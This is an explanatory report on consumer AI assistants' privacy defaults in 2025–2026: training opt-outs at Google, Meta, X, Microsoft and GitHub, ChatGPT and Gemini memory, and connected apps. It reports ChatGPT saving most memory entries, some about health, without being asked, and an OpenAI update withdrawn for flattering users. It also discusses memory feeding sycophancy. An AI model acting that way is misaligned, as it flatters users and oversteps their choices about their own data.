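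In October 2026, someone who turned off Keep Activity lost their saved history and the use of connected apps such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. They also couldn't give Gemini tasks that needed its remote browser or remote computer, and they couldn't make calls or send messages through it on a smartwatch. Phone, Messages and WhatsApp still worked on an Android phone. Add the value of these lost features, $a$, to the earlier condition for ChatGPT's tied switch, and a person refuses training only if

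$$t > c + h + a$$

where $t$ is how much they mind training, $c$ the effort of changing the setting and $h$ the value of their history. The July 2025 change made $a$ smaller by releasing the phone apps. The new tasks made it larger again, at least for people who use them. Somebody who only asks Gemini the occasional question loses little, while somebody who has it manage their email and errands loses most of what they use it for.

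In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying subscriber asks why Google forces people to choose between the context of their projects and the privacy of their data, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI let them turn off training and keep their history.

### The split announced in November 2026

Google's new settings let people keep their history and refuse training. *Vos conversations Gemini ne doivent plus forcément servir à entraîner l’IA* (Aubard, 2026) dates the announcement to 16 November and describes a worldwide rollout over the following weeks. People who want to keep their history should then need to change only one setting to refuse training.

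For people who turn history off, Google will keep future chats for around two months instead of 72 hours, about twenty times as long (McNeal, 2026, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*). That is about twice the 30 days for which OpenAI may keep a temporary chat. The change hurts people who had turned off Keep Activity because they wanted Google to store as little as possible.

McNeal also reports that, according to Google, both training and history are off by default. This would reverse the default for training, since Google's help pages still described the combined setting as on for adults a week before the announcement. It would be surprising for history, because new users would have no saved chats until they turned it on. McNeal's instructions for turning the settings on begin with history already off, so McNeal may be describing that case and not the default for everyone.

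The effect of an opt-in default depends largely on how Google treats existing users. If it carries over their choices, as it apparently did in 2025, training will stay on for most adults who never changed Keep Activity, and the new default will apply only to new users. If it turns training off for everyone until they agree, Google will give up most of the consumer chats it trains on, the opposite of the change Anthropic made a year earlier.

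## Meta AI, Grok and Copilot: assistants attached to larger services

People open ChatGPT or Claude because they want an assistant, but they often come across Meta AI, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot while reading messages, scrolling through a feed or searching the web. The company behind the service usually already has an account for them, a long settings menu and an advertising business. A person who keeps the default settings may therefore let the company use their posts or searches as well as their chats, and the opt-out setting may be in a menu they have never opened.

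### Meta AI: no training switch

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and has put its assistant, Meta AI, in all four. More than a billion people used Meta AI every month by October 2025, according to Meta (2025).

The Stanford researchers who compared privacy policies that year found that Meta appeared to train on chats by default and offered no clear way to refuse. AARP, the American organisation for older people, says in a guide that was online in July 2026 that Meta gives users no way to opt out of training on their posts.

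According to the guide, someone chatting with an AI on Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp can type "/reset-ai" to delete the assistant's copy of the conversation, or "/reset-all-ais" to do this for all their AI chats. The user's own copy stays, and neither command can remove anything from a model that has already trained on the chat.

The second remedy is a form in Facebook's Help Center for objecting to Meta's use of personal information in AI training. Meta doesn't promise to grant the request. The form's title refers to "third party information", so it seems to be mainly for personal details that Meta got from other sources, and it may not help a person who objects to training on their own chats.

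Strictly speaking, Meta AI has no training default for American users, because it has no training setting. Users who object to training can only stop using the assistant, or stop posting publicly if they object to training on posts. ChatGPT users in 2023 could refuse training by giving up their chat history, because one switch controlled both, but Meta AI users have to give up the whole service. The number of people whose chats Meta can train on therefore reflects how many find the assistant useful, and is almost no evidence of how many are willing to contribute.

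### Meta AI chats and advertising

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that, from 16 December, these chats would also influence which posts, short videos and ads people see on its platforms. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that the change includes conversations held through Meta's Ray-Ban Display smart glasses.

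Meta began notifying users on 7 October, in its apps and by email, ten weeks before the change took effect. Users can't opt out of having their AI chats used for personalisation, according to TechYes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*. They can only adjust the results, through Ads Preferences and the controls for their feed. For example, a user can ask for fewer ads about boots, but Meta can still use their next chat about trails.

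Meta promises not to show people ads based on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, so asking Meta AI about a rash shouldn't lead to ads for skin creams. The promise covers only ads, so it doesn't rule out Meta recommending an eczema support group. It also depends on Meta classifying topics correctly. If someone with a rash asks which washing powder has no perfume, the question is about health, but Meta could treat it as a question about shopping.

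People can limit the effect by keeping their accounts separate. Meta combines AI chats only across accounts that a user has added to the same Accounts Center, its menu for managing several Meta accounts. If someone hasn't added WhatsApp, what they ask Meta AI there won't affect the ads they see on Instagram. Some people may have linked their accounts years ago, to log in more easily or to post in two places at once, when the link had nothing to do with an assistant. Meta's change gave that earlier choice a new consequence, as Google's did when it separated the phone apps from Gemini's history setting.

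Meta said it was making the change in "most regions" and hoped to extend it everywhere soon. It did not name the exceptions, but press reports at the time listed the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users there kept the earlier arrangement when the change took effect.

ChatGPT and Copilot also show ads, but both let users turn personalisation off. Meta has a weaker case for refusing a similar switch than either of them would, because it already used people's likes and posts to choose the ads in its feeds. Users who kept their chats out of ad targeting would still have seen personalised ads.

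### Grok: the setting users found in July 2024

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, an assistant available on the social network X, formerly Twitter. In July 2024, X users noticed that a setting allowing X to train Grok on their data was already on. ABC News reported that X had quietly activated it.

The setting covered posts as well as conversations with Grok, so people who had never used Grok contributed their posts by default. The training switches at OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, concern people who use the assistant.

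Users could refuse with one click, but they had to find the box first. Shacknews' *How to turn off X/Twitter Grok AI training & data sharing* gives the route as Settings, then "Privacy and safety", then "Data sharing and personalization", then "Grok". X didn't offer the option in its mobile apps at first, so people who used X only on a phone had to sign in through a browser.

Engadget's *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training* notes that X's help page on opting out had been online since at least May. But people don't search for opt-out instructions if they don't know they have been opted in, and Engadget criticised X for never making clear that it was opting everyone in.

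If X ever publishes its numbers, we should read them with the missing notice in mind. Anthropic's existing users had to press a button on a screen that showed the training switch, so anyone who left it on at least had a chance to see it. Before July 2024, nearly all of X's users would have had the setting on whatever they thought about training, much like the Austrians in the organ donation chart. The setting led to legal action against X in Europe, where the law requires more of a company than a help page.

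### Grok's settings in 2026

The training setting is still an opt-out. X has moved it to a menu named "Grok & Third-party Collaborators", which gives little hint that it concerns training. X has also widened the setting's label, which referred to "your posts" in 2024 and now refers to "your public data". According to X's help page, this includes public posts, the reposts and other engagement they attract, public audio conversations, and profile details such as name and biography. The label mentions xAI as well as Grok.

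Users who opt out can keep using Grok, but four things stay outside the refusal.

When a user rates an answer from Grok, X may use the conversation for training, as OpenAI and Anthropic may with their own assistants. X says it may also use "related data" but doesn't define the term.

X also warns that Grok powers some of its features, including recommendations, and that opting out "does not prevent a deployed model from learning" through normal use. Language models don't ordinarily change their parameters when people use them, so X may only mean that the feed adapts to what a person clicks on. But the wording would also cover systems that X keeps updating with users' behaviour, which most people would call training.

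Grok can still search public posts to answer other people's questions. To prevent this, a user has to make the account private, which also keeps their posts out of training, but they lose their public audience. Making the account private doesn't cover chats with Grok, so the user still needs the training setting to keep those out of training.

A separate setting controls whether X may share a person's profile, posts, interests and conversations with xAI to personalize Grok's answers. Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting posts, lists a third setting on the same screen for Grok's memory of conversations. Someone who wants Grok to use as little of their data as possible has to turn off all three. Even then, a chat they have published through a share link remains public until they remove it.

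X also lets users delete all their Grok conversations at once, and removes them from its systems within 30 days unless it needs them for security or legal reasons.

These instructions cover Grok on X. xAI also offers Grok as a separate app and website with its own data controls, so anyone who uses both should check both. As the subscriber on Google's forum pointed out, people can refuse training there and still keep their chat history.

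### Microsoft's 2024 announcement

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several assistants with different rules. The consumer Copilot is a general chatbot for people with personal accounts. A second Copilot works inside Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs, and GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code.

In August 2024, Microsoft set out its plan for the consumer version of Copilot in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*. It would train Copilot's models on data from Copilot, its search engine Bing and its news service MSN, including how people responded to ads. Starting in October, it would offer ways to opt out, and it would wait at least 15 days after telling users about them before it began training.

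Microsoft handled this much better than X had a few months earlier. It announced the change in advance, promised notices inside its products, and gave users time to respond. It limited training to signed-in users who gave their age as 18 or over, and promised to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details before training. According to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), it would also blur faces in images.

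In the announcement, Microsoft twice promised to "always ask first", but it notified people and let them opt out instead of asking. Anyone who missed the notice, or saw it and meant to deal with it later, had their data used for training without having answered.

Whether Microsoft trained on chats by default depended on where people lived. It initially excluded the European Economic Area "until further notice". By December 2025, its list of excluded places was Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. The European Economic Area was no longer on the list, so Microsoft had apparently begun training on Europeans' chats.

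Unlike at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whether Microsoft used people's data for training also depended on whether they paid. Microsoft's original list of exclusions, which Office Watch's *Is Microsoft using your data to train Copilot AI* quotes, included anyone logged in with a Personal or Family subscription to Microsoft 365, its package of office programs. Later the list covered only subscribers who used Copilot within the office programs. Elsewhere on the same help page, Microsoft still excluded "any Microsoft 365 consumer users", so it was unclear which rule applied to subscribers who used the separate Copilot app.

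### Two weaker promises, then a reversal

Microsoft changed two other promises for users of this app between December 2025 and August 2026:

| | December 2025 | August 2026, older app |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Never used for training, whatever the user's settings | Treated as part of the conversation, so used unless the user opts out |
| What opting out covers | Past, present and future conversations | Future conversations |

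The first change matters to people who relied on the old rule. Someone might have left training on because they didn't mind contributing their chats, and uploaded a tenancy agreement because Microsoft had promised not to train on files. Under the later rule, the same settings allowed Microsoft to train on the next document they uploaded.

The second change weakened Microsoft's opt-out so that, like OpenAI's, it protects only new conversations. The December version had been the strongest in this comparison, since even Anthropic's promise about stored chats excludes training runs that have already begun. Microsoft had allowed itself 30 days to apply an opt-out throughout its systems.

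Microsoft changed its approach on 18 August 2026, when it began replacing the consumer app with an updated one merged with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. Microsoft states that when people use the new app with a personal account, it doesn't train foundation models (large general models adapted for many products) on their prompts, Copilot's responses or the contents of their files. OpenAI, Anthropic and X make an exception to their training opt-outs for feedback. Microsoft doesn't train these models on feedback, though it may use it to improve Copilot in other ways.

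Microsoft changed its general privacy statement to match. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the July and September versions and found that Microsoft had removed the sentence about training on Copilot data unless users opt out. The privacy controls that Microsoft describes for the new app don't include a training switch, presumably because there is no longer any training to turn off.

Because the promise is limited to "foundation" models, Microsoft could keep it and still train smaller models on chats, for example to choose ads or detect abuse. In the November version of its privacy statement, Microsoft (2026) still reserves a general right to develop and train AI models, including large language models, with people's data. The new promise also covers only the Copilot app and doesn't mention Bing searches or reading on MSN, which were part of the 2024 plan.

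Microsoft doesn't explain the reversal on these pages. One likely reason is the merger. The company already promised not to train on conversations in Word, Excel and Outlook, and the new app opens these programs and their files directly. Having two training rules in one window would have been confusing, and applying the weaker protection to office documents would have been much harder to defend than applying the stronger protection to chats.

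Whatever the reason, this is the clearest case so far of a large company dropping a training default after nearly two years. It suggests that companies can stop training on consumer chats by default once they have started.

The change doesn't reach everyone at once. According to Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026), Microsoft automatically moves people who use Copilot on the web, but phone users have to download the new app. Until they do, the older rules apply, and training is on unless they have refused it or belong to an excluded group. During the changeover, then, someone who did nothing was out of training on a laptop but still in it on a phone.

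### What Copilot still does with personal chats

Microsoft no longer uses chats to train its main models, but it still uses them for advertising. People without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see ads in Copilot. If ad personalisation is on, Microsoft can choose the ads using chat history, saved memories and data from its other products. If it is off, the ads depend on the latest part of the current conversation. Users under 18 don't get personalised ads.

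Another setting, "One shared experience", lets Copilot chats affect what people see on Bing, MSN and Microsoft's browser, Edge, and lets activity there affect Copilot. If the person with the rash asks Copilot about holidays by the sea, MSN might show them travel articles. Turning this setting off does not affect ads, which have their own control. Microsoft's instructions explain how to turn both settings off, which suggests they are on by default. In the older app, however, Microsoft asked people in some countries before personalising ads.

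Copilot therefore handles chats much as Meta AI does, but it lets users refuse far more. It has separate switches for personalised ads and for the exchange of data between services, and Meta offers its users neither.

Human review is harder to refuse. For the older app, Microsoft said that people might read conversations to improve the product or keep it safe, and that users couldn't opt out. It also said that outside research organisations reviewed conversation logs, for example to study how people look for extremist content. Microsoft stored the conversations for 18 months by default, the same period as Google.

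### Work accounts in the merged app

Microsoft doesn't train on chats from work or school accounts, and the 2024 announcement didn't change this. Staff sign in to these accounts through Entra, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users, and the organisation's own security and retention rules apply.

The merged Copilot app accepts both personal and work accounts and has a button to switch between them. Microsoft promises that data won't pass from one account to the other. Employers can't see what people do in their personal accounts.

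The remaining risk is that an employee pastes company material into a personal chat by mistake. Office Watch warns that this is now easier to do, because both accounts are in the same window and only the background colour shows which one is open. Before August, this mistake could have put the material into Microsoft's training data. In the new app, the material is no longer used to train the foundation models, but it would still be outside the employer's control, in an account whose history can influence ads.

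### GitHub Copilot and LinkedIn

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs the largest site where programmers store and share code, introduced a training default four months before the consumer Copilot dropped its own. It announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, that from 24 April it would train on data from people using the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of GitHub Copilot unless they opted out. The change did not affect Business and Enterprise customers.

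The Copilot interaction data includes programmers' questions, Copilot's suggestions, pieces of code, file names and project structure, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub may share it with Microsoft but not with the other companies whose models it offers. The Decoder reports that GitHub kept the settings of people who had already opted out. heise online's *Only with opt-out* adds that students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are exempt, so some people who pay nothing are better protected than Pro+ subscribers.

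GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, justified the change by citing tests with data from Microsoft's own employees, after which programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions. This is better evidence than the general claim that more data improves models, because the tests measured the benefit of this kind of data for this product. They don't show that GitHub needed an opt-out policy to get that benefit, since they didn't use data that customers had contributed by default.

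Microsoft's group now has products with nearly the same name but opposite training defaults. A programmer who reads that Copilot doesn't train on personal chats could wrongly assume that this includes the Copilot in their code editor.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft also owns, resembles X more than GitHub. In September 2024, members noticed that a setting named "Data for Generative AI Improvement" was already on, which let LinkedIn train AI on their profiles and posts. LinkedIn initially excluded members in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but began using their data in November 2025 unless they opted out. Turning the setting off doesn't undo past training. LinkedIn's data is probably more sensitive than X's in one way, because members write their profiles for employers and can't easily leave out identifying details.

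### The three assistants in late 2026

| | Meta AI | Grok on X | Microsoft Copilot, personal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Yes | Yes, and on public posts | Older app: yes, outside excluded countries. Updated app: not for foundation models |
| Notice | Ten weeks before chats began to influence ads and feeds | Help page by May 2024, but no clear notice | Announced in August 2024, before training began |
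| Route to refuse training | No general switch for US users | Setting under "Grok & Third-party Collaborators" | Older app: training switch. Updated app: none needed |
| What refusing training leaves in place | Not applicable | Rated chats, Grok-powered features, search of public posts, personalisation | Ads, sharing with Bing, Edge and MSN, human review (stated for the older app) |
| Can users stop chats from personalising ads or answers? | Ads: no, in most regions | Answers: yes, separate setting | Ads: yes, separate setting |

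## Memory that is on unless turned off

Turning off training in ChatGPT does not turn off memory, which has its own settings and lets the assistant draw on a user's old chats to answer new questions. OpenAI and Google both introduced memory as an opt-out feature for most users.

### How an assistant remembers

With memory, the company stores text about the user separately from the model and adds relevant parts to the model's input when the user asks something. Unlike training, this leaves the model unchanged, so the company can delete a memory completely by deleting every copy.

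The simplest form of memory is a list of short notes, which ChatGPT calls saved memories. If a user writes "remember that I don't own a car", or just mentions not owning one, the model can call an internal tool named "bio" that adds, changes or deletes an entry. Entries stay on the list until deleted. Gemini has a similar list, which users can view and edit, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

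Saved memories go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many past chats and works out what might be useful later. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the process revises stored memories. After a trip, for example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. Since June 2026, users with the updated version can read a summary of the results.

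ChatGPT can also search old conversations when a question requires it, such as when a user asks what they decided about the kitchen last spring. It doesn't search them for every answer.

| Form of memory | What the user can see | What the user may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The list of entries, and a "Memory updated" notice when one changes | Why ChatGPT saved an entry |
| Summary from past chats | An overview the user can correct | Details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary" |
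| Search of old chats | Links to chats under the answer, labelled "Sources" | Other factors that shaped the answer |

ChatGPT's memory became harder to check as it became more useful. In 2024 a user could read the whole list in a few minutes. OpenAI says the newer summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers. Users can ask ChatGPT for more detail, but the reply is also generated, so they can't rely on it to be complete. Some users can switch back to the older list.

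ChatGPT may use remembered details when it writes web searches, so it can send a user's dietary preference to an outside search provider.

### ChatGPT's defaults, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of users in February 2024. The main changes since then are in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and the company's updates to its original announcement:

| Date | What changed | Default outside Europe | Default in Europe |
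|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | Saved memories for Plus subscribers | On | Not yet available (nor in Korea) |
| 5 September 2024 | Saved memories for Free, Team and Enterprise users | On | Not stated |
| 10 April 2025 | Use of past chats for Plus and Pro | On if memory was already on | Off, from 8 May |
| 3 June 2025 | Use of recent chats for Free users | On if memory was already on | Off, with a prompt to turn it on |
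| 4 June 2026 | "Improved memory", starting with Plus and Pro in the United States | On, with a notice | Not stated |

OpenAI didn't say in its 2024 release notes that memory was on by default, but it later wrote about people who had "opted out of memory", which implies that it was. "Europe" in the table means the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. OpenAI didn't explain in the release notes why memory was off by default there, but European data protection law is the likely reason.

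Outside Europe, people who had left ChatGPT's memory on got each upgrade by default. Someone who never changed the settings had a list of notes in 2024. By the summer of 2025 ChatGPT could also use their past conversations, and a year later they were on improved memory. People who had turned memory off didn't get the 2025 upgrade unless they opted back in. But many people may have left memory on because a short list seemed harmless, and OpenAI treated that as permission for much broader memory.

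The 2025 change also let ChatGPT draw on "all your past conversations" for Plus and Pro subscribers, including chats from before memory existed. Someone who asked about a miscarriage in 2023 had no reason then to think that ChatGPT might use that conversation to answer a later question.

ChatGPT subscribers get more memory than free users. Free users initially got a lighter version that covered recent chats, while subscribers got a longer-term one. In June 2026, OpenAI doubled the memory capacity of Plus and Pro accounts. It also cut the computing needed to run the background process for free users to about a fifth of the previous amount, which made it affordable to offer them the new version too.

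OpenAI keeps improved memory off in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data unless an administrator makes it available. The contract that lets American health organisations share patient data with a supplier does not cover the feature, and OpenAI warns them not to enter such data when using it.

If a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Turning off "Reference saved memories" stops ChatGPT from using saved memories but doesn't delete them, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. It also turns off the use of chat history. Neither choice stops OpenAI from using some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

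Since August 2025, users have been able to give a project (a folder of related chats) its own memory, which ChatGPT doesn't use outside that project. Temporary chats have been able to draw on memory since August 2026, but by default they don't.

### Gemini and Claude

In August 2025, Google introduced a setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats, and turned it on by default. It began with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a few countries. TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to* said users would have to make "a slight effort" to opt out. The switch was in the settings under "Personal context".

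The default doesn't seem to apply everywhere. MemoryPlugin's *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Gemini's memory is unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria, and on work, school and supervised accounts. It also reports that memory works only when Keep Activity is on. If so, people who refused training also lost memory before Google announced that it would split that setting.

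In November 2026, Google added a switch that turns Gemini's memory off completely, according to Ubergizmo's *Stop Google Gemini From Remembering Everything* (2026). Google already had a switch for past chats, so the new one presumably also covers facts users have asked Gemini to save. Turning memory off doesn't erase what Gemini has already stored, which users have to delete separately in a memory panel on the same screen.

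The Ubergizmo article wrongly says that turning memory off also stops Google from training on users' chats and from saving them permanently. The Keep Activity setting controls both, so someone who followed the article could leave training on while believing they had turned it off.

Anthropic added memory to Claude in September 2025 for its Team and Enterprise plans, and in October for Pro and Max. It described the feature as optional, which could mean opt-in or opt-out.

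### Making ChatGPT forget an illness

Suppose an American with a Plus account learns in March 2026 that they have epilepsy. They ask ChatGPT one question about driving and upload the neurologist's letter. They have also connected Gmail to get help with travel bookings. In October they start using ChatGPT to apply for jobs and want it to forget the diagnosis.

OpenAI's older help page gave two steps, which were to delete the saved memory and the chat where the user first shared the information. The current page lists more places to check:

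| Where the diagnosis may remain | What removes it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| The chat about driving | Deleting the chat | Archiving or locking it |
| Later chats that mention the epilepsy | Deleting each of them | Deleting only the first chat |
| Saved memories | Deleting the entry, or telling ChatGPT to forget it | Deleting the chat, or turning memory off |
| Memory summary | Deleting the item from the summary | "Don't mention this again" |
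| The letter in the file library | Deleting the file there | Deleting the chat |
| Appointment emails in Gmail | Deleting the emails, or disconnecting Gmail to stop further access | Disconnecting Gmail doesn't remove chats that already used the emails |

Memory can cause ChatGPT to repeat a personal detail in later chats, which are easy to overlook. If someone has told ChatGPT they have epilepsy and later asks for holiday ideas, it might recommend somewhere near a hospital because of the epilepsy, and that chat then contains the diagnosis too. The longer memory has been on, the more of these chats there may be. ChatGPT's search can help find them, but searching for "epilepsy" might miss a chat that only mentions seizures.

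It probably makes sense to delete chats and files before memories. OpenAI warns that if someone turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. The background process could presumably do the same if someone deletes an item from the summary but keeps the chat it came from.

The same problem affects the broadest control, "Delete and turn off memory", which OpenAI added in June 2026. It deletes everything shown in the summary with one click but does not delete past chats. A person who used it in October and turned memory on again in December could find their epilepsy mentioned in the summary again.

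Changes to memory, including deletions, can take a while to spread through OpenAI's systems, and the company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Deletion does not affect a model that has already trained on the chat.

In October 2026, OpenAI introduced an option to lock a chat, which hides it from the ordinary history and puts it behind a PIN. ChatGPT doesn't use new messages in a locked chat to personalise other conversations, but it keeps what it remembered from the chat before the user locked it. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT can use the whole conversation for memory again.

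### "Don't mention this again"

A quicker option is to select a detail in the memory summary and choose "Don't mention this again", or to tell ChatGPT in a chat not to bring it up. OpenAI says this reduces future references to the detail without deleting the chat, file or email it came from.

Asking ChatGPT not to mention something may even add to what OpenAI stores. In its announcement of the new memory, the company gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should remember. To follow it, ChatGPT needs some record that Stan is the person to avoid. Similarly, a user's request not to mention their epilepsy probably gives ChatGPT another reason to keep a record of the word.

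For some people, the better choice is to keep their chats but stop ChatGPT from drawing on them. Someone whose father has died may not want ChatGPT to suggest birthday presents for him, but may want to keep the chats in which they planned his last birthday. This option doesn't help someone who is worried about who else could read the information, because a partner who opens the account can still find the original chat, and a court can still order OpenAI to preserve it.

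"Don't mention this again" could mislead people who want the information deleted. It sounds final, and if ChatGPT complies, the user sees what they would see after a real deletion.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined saved memories from real accounts in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They used records donated by 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained them under European data protection law, which lets people request a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers searched these records for the confirmation that the "bio" tool returns when it updates memory. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people, about 32 each on average, and traced every entry to the message that triggered it.

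Only 84 of these messages, or 4 percent, contained an explicit request such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT saved memories from the other 96 percent without such a request. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's descriptions. Its older help page defines saved memories as details users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, and the 2026 announcement says saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

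The 4 percent figure may be somewhat too low. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for trigger words, and the examples they list are all English, while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search could have missed a request in Italian. Even if the true share were five times as high, ChatGPT would still have saved about 80 percent of the entries unprompted.

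The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o label the entries. It classed 28 percent as containing personal data as European law defines it, and 7 percent as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Health was the most common of these, and 35 percent of participants had health information in memory.

In 2024, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details such as health unless users asked it to. Researchers studied 2,050 memory entries, of which GPT-4o labeled 7 percent, or about 144, as sensitive. Users had explicitly requested 84 of the entries. Even if all 84 were sensitive, which is very unlikely, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive entries without a request. The true share could be well above or below 7 percent, because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on only 74 percent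 of a sample of 100 entries, compared with 88 percent agreement between two human annotators. According to OpenAI's current help page, sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

Dash and colleagues also report that 52 percent of entries contained psychological information. Some of their examples are intimate, such as a note that the user has been lonely despite having friends and family. But nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a "desire", which includes any preference or goal, so a note that somebody wants a shorter cover letter might qualify. The other figures are a better guide to how sensitive the list is.

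### How accurate the entries were

The study reports that 84 percent of memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. It measured this by checking how many of an entry's words also appeared in the user's history. That is a weak test of accuracy because common words match easily, and because the history included earlier memories, so an entry that repeated an old mistake would score well.

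In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well the user's context supported each entry. It rated 77 percent of entries as stating or paraphrasing something in that context, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Agreement with human annotators was about 94 percent on 50 entries, much higher than in the first test.

Nine percent of entries were doubtful, about three for each person with a saved list. Not all of these were wrong. In one case, the model had taken a user's name from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. In another, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true, though the request could have been for a friend's party.

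Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how ChatGPT has remembered a dislike of lentils since the reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without them. ChatGPT treated a request for one meal plan as a standing preference. If that guess is wrong, the user may never know, because they stop seeing recipes with lentils.

The study is a limited guide to memory in late 2026. Its participants came from an online platform for paid research and needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Almost three quarters were men, and two thirds were under 35. People who use ChatGPT less would probably have shorter lists. The study also covers only the saved list, the part of memory users can inspect most easily. Its method of searching for "bio" entries would not work on the background summary.

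To prevent sensitive memories, Dash and colleagues also trained models to reword a question before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94 percent of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. But the rewording also changed what the questions meant. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the rewritten questions scored between 0.38 and 0.59 against the originals. A person asking about a drug interaction needs to say what they take, and hiding that would make the answer worse.

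### Whether memory improves the answers

Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026) repeats figures from OpenAI's own tests, in which ChatGPT's success at recalling relevant facts about the user rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 82.8 percent with the 2026 one. In one of OpenAI's examples of how memory can help, a user asked what to buy for an underwater camera flash. ChatGPT gave a general checklist without memory, but with memory it named a part that fits the user's camera and housing, and warned that probably no single part would work with both of their flashes.

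Old memories can also make answers worse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user back home in California asks for takeaway places that are still open, and ChatGPT suggests restaurants in Singapore because its memory of the user's location is out of date. OpenAI reports a substantial improvement on questions like this, whose right answers change over time.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. These tests all reward the use of memory, so they wouldn't detect an assistant that brings up someone's marathon training when they ask how to boil an egg, or one that agrees with the user more as it learns their opinions.

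A more serious worry is that memory could make an assistant too quick to agree with users. It is more serious because users may welcome the agreement. Dash and colleagues warn that continually adapting answers to a person's stated beliefs could confine them to a "conversational filter bubble", though they didn't measure this. The mechanism is plausible. Eleven percent of the entries they classed as psychological recorded a belief, and a model that has learned to please people could use such a note to work out which answer the user would like. Memory should affect which recipes an assistant suggests to a vegetarian, but not what it tells them about whether a supplement works.

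In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the answers had become overly agreeable. Four days earlier, it had announced an update in its release notes that changed both when the model saved memories and how it responded. OpenAI did not link the agreeableness to memory in the notes, and the change in how the model responded is the more likely cause. The episode shows that a company can release a version that flatters its users and notice only afterwards.

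One journalist's experience suggests that memory can get in the way even when it is accurate. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, the writer reports that Gemini's answers became more focused and stopped bringing in details from unrelated chats. The writer also no longer had to phrase questions carefully to avoid triggering an old memory. This was one person who knew the setting was off and may have expected the result. But a test of recall can't measure the effort of managing what the assistant knows.

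### Whether people know about memory and want it

The donated records offer a little evidence on what users want. Of the 65 people with saved memories, 25 had asked ChatGPT to save or change one at least once, so they evidently knew about the feature and had a use for it. The other 40 had saved memories but no detected request. Some of them may have liked the results and others may not have known the memories existed, but chat records don't show which.

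The 96 percent figure doesn't settle the question either, because it counts entries, and a user who is happy with memory might never ask for one if ChatGPT saves the right things unprompted. It does mean that if ChatGPT saved only what people explicitly requested, almost all of these notes and most of the convenience they provide would not exist.

OpenAI has made ChatGPT's memory easier to notice by adding a "Memory updated" notice in 2024, after feedback from its first test, and a list of sources under answers in 2026. Both help only if the user looks at the right moment. The notice appears during a chat, when the user can still object, but the background process can revise the summary when they aren't using ChatGPT.

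When OpenAI offered the use of past chats in Europe in 2025, people had to turn it on, and free users got a prompt asking them to. The share who turned it on could be better evidence of demand for this kind of memory, though the prompt may have persuaded some people to agree. OpenAI doesn't give that share in its announcements or release notes.

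## Connected apps and shared conversations

Training and memory mostly concern what people type into a chat. When someone connects an app such as email, the assistant can also read what others have written to them, including messages from long before they used an assistant. Companies usually ask before connecting an app, so the default is off. But most people agree to the connection for one task, such as finding a hotel booking, and other settings determine what else the company may do with the data.

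### What happens when someone connects a mailbox

The person with the rash, who lives in the United States, wants ChatGPT to find an email from a skin clinic. They choose Gmail in ChatGPT's settings and sign in to Google, which lists the permissions ChatGPT is requesting. Reading and sending mail are separate permissions. If they agree, Google gives ChatGPT a digital key to the mailbox, not the password. The key normally works until they disconnect Gmail.

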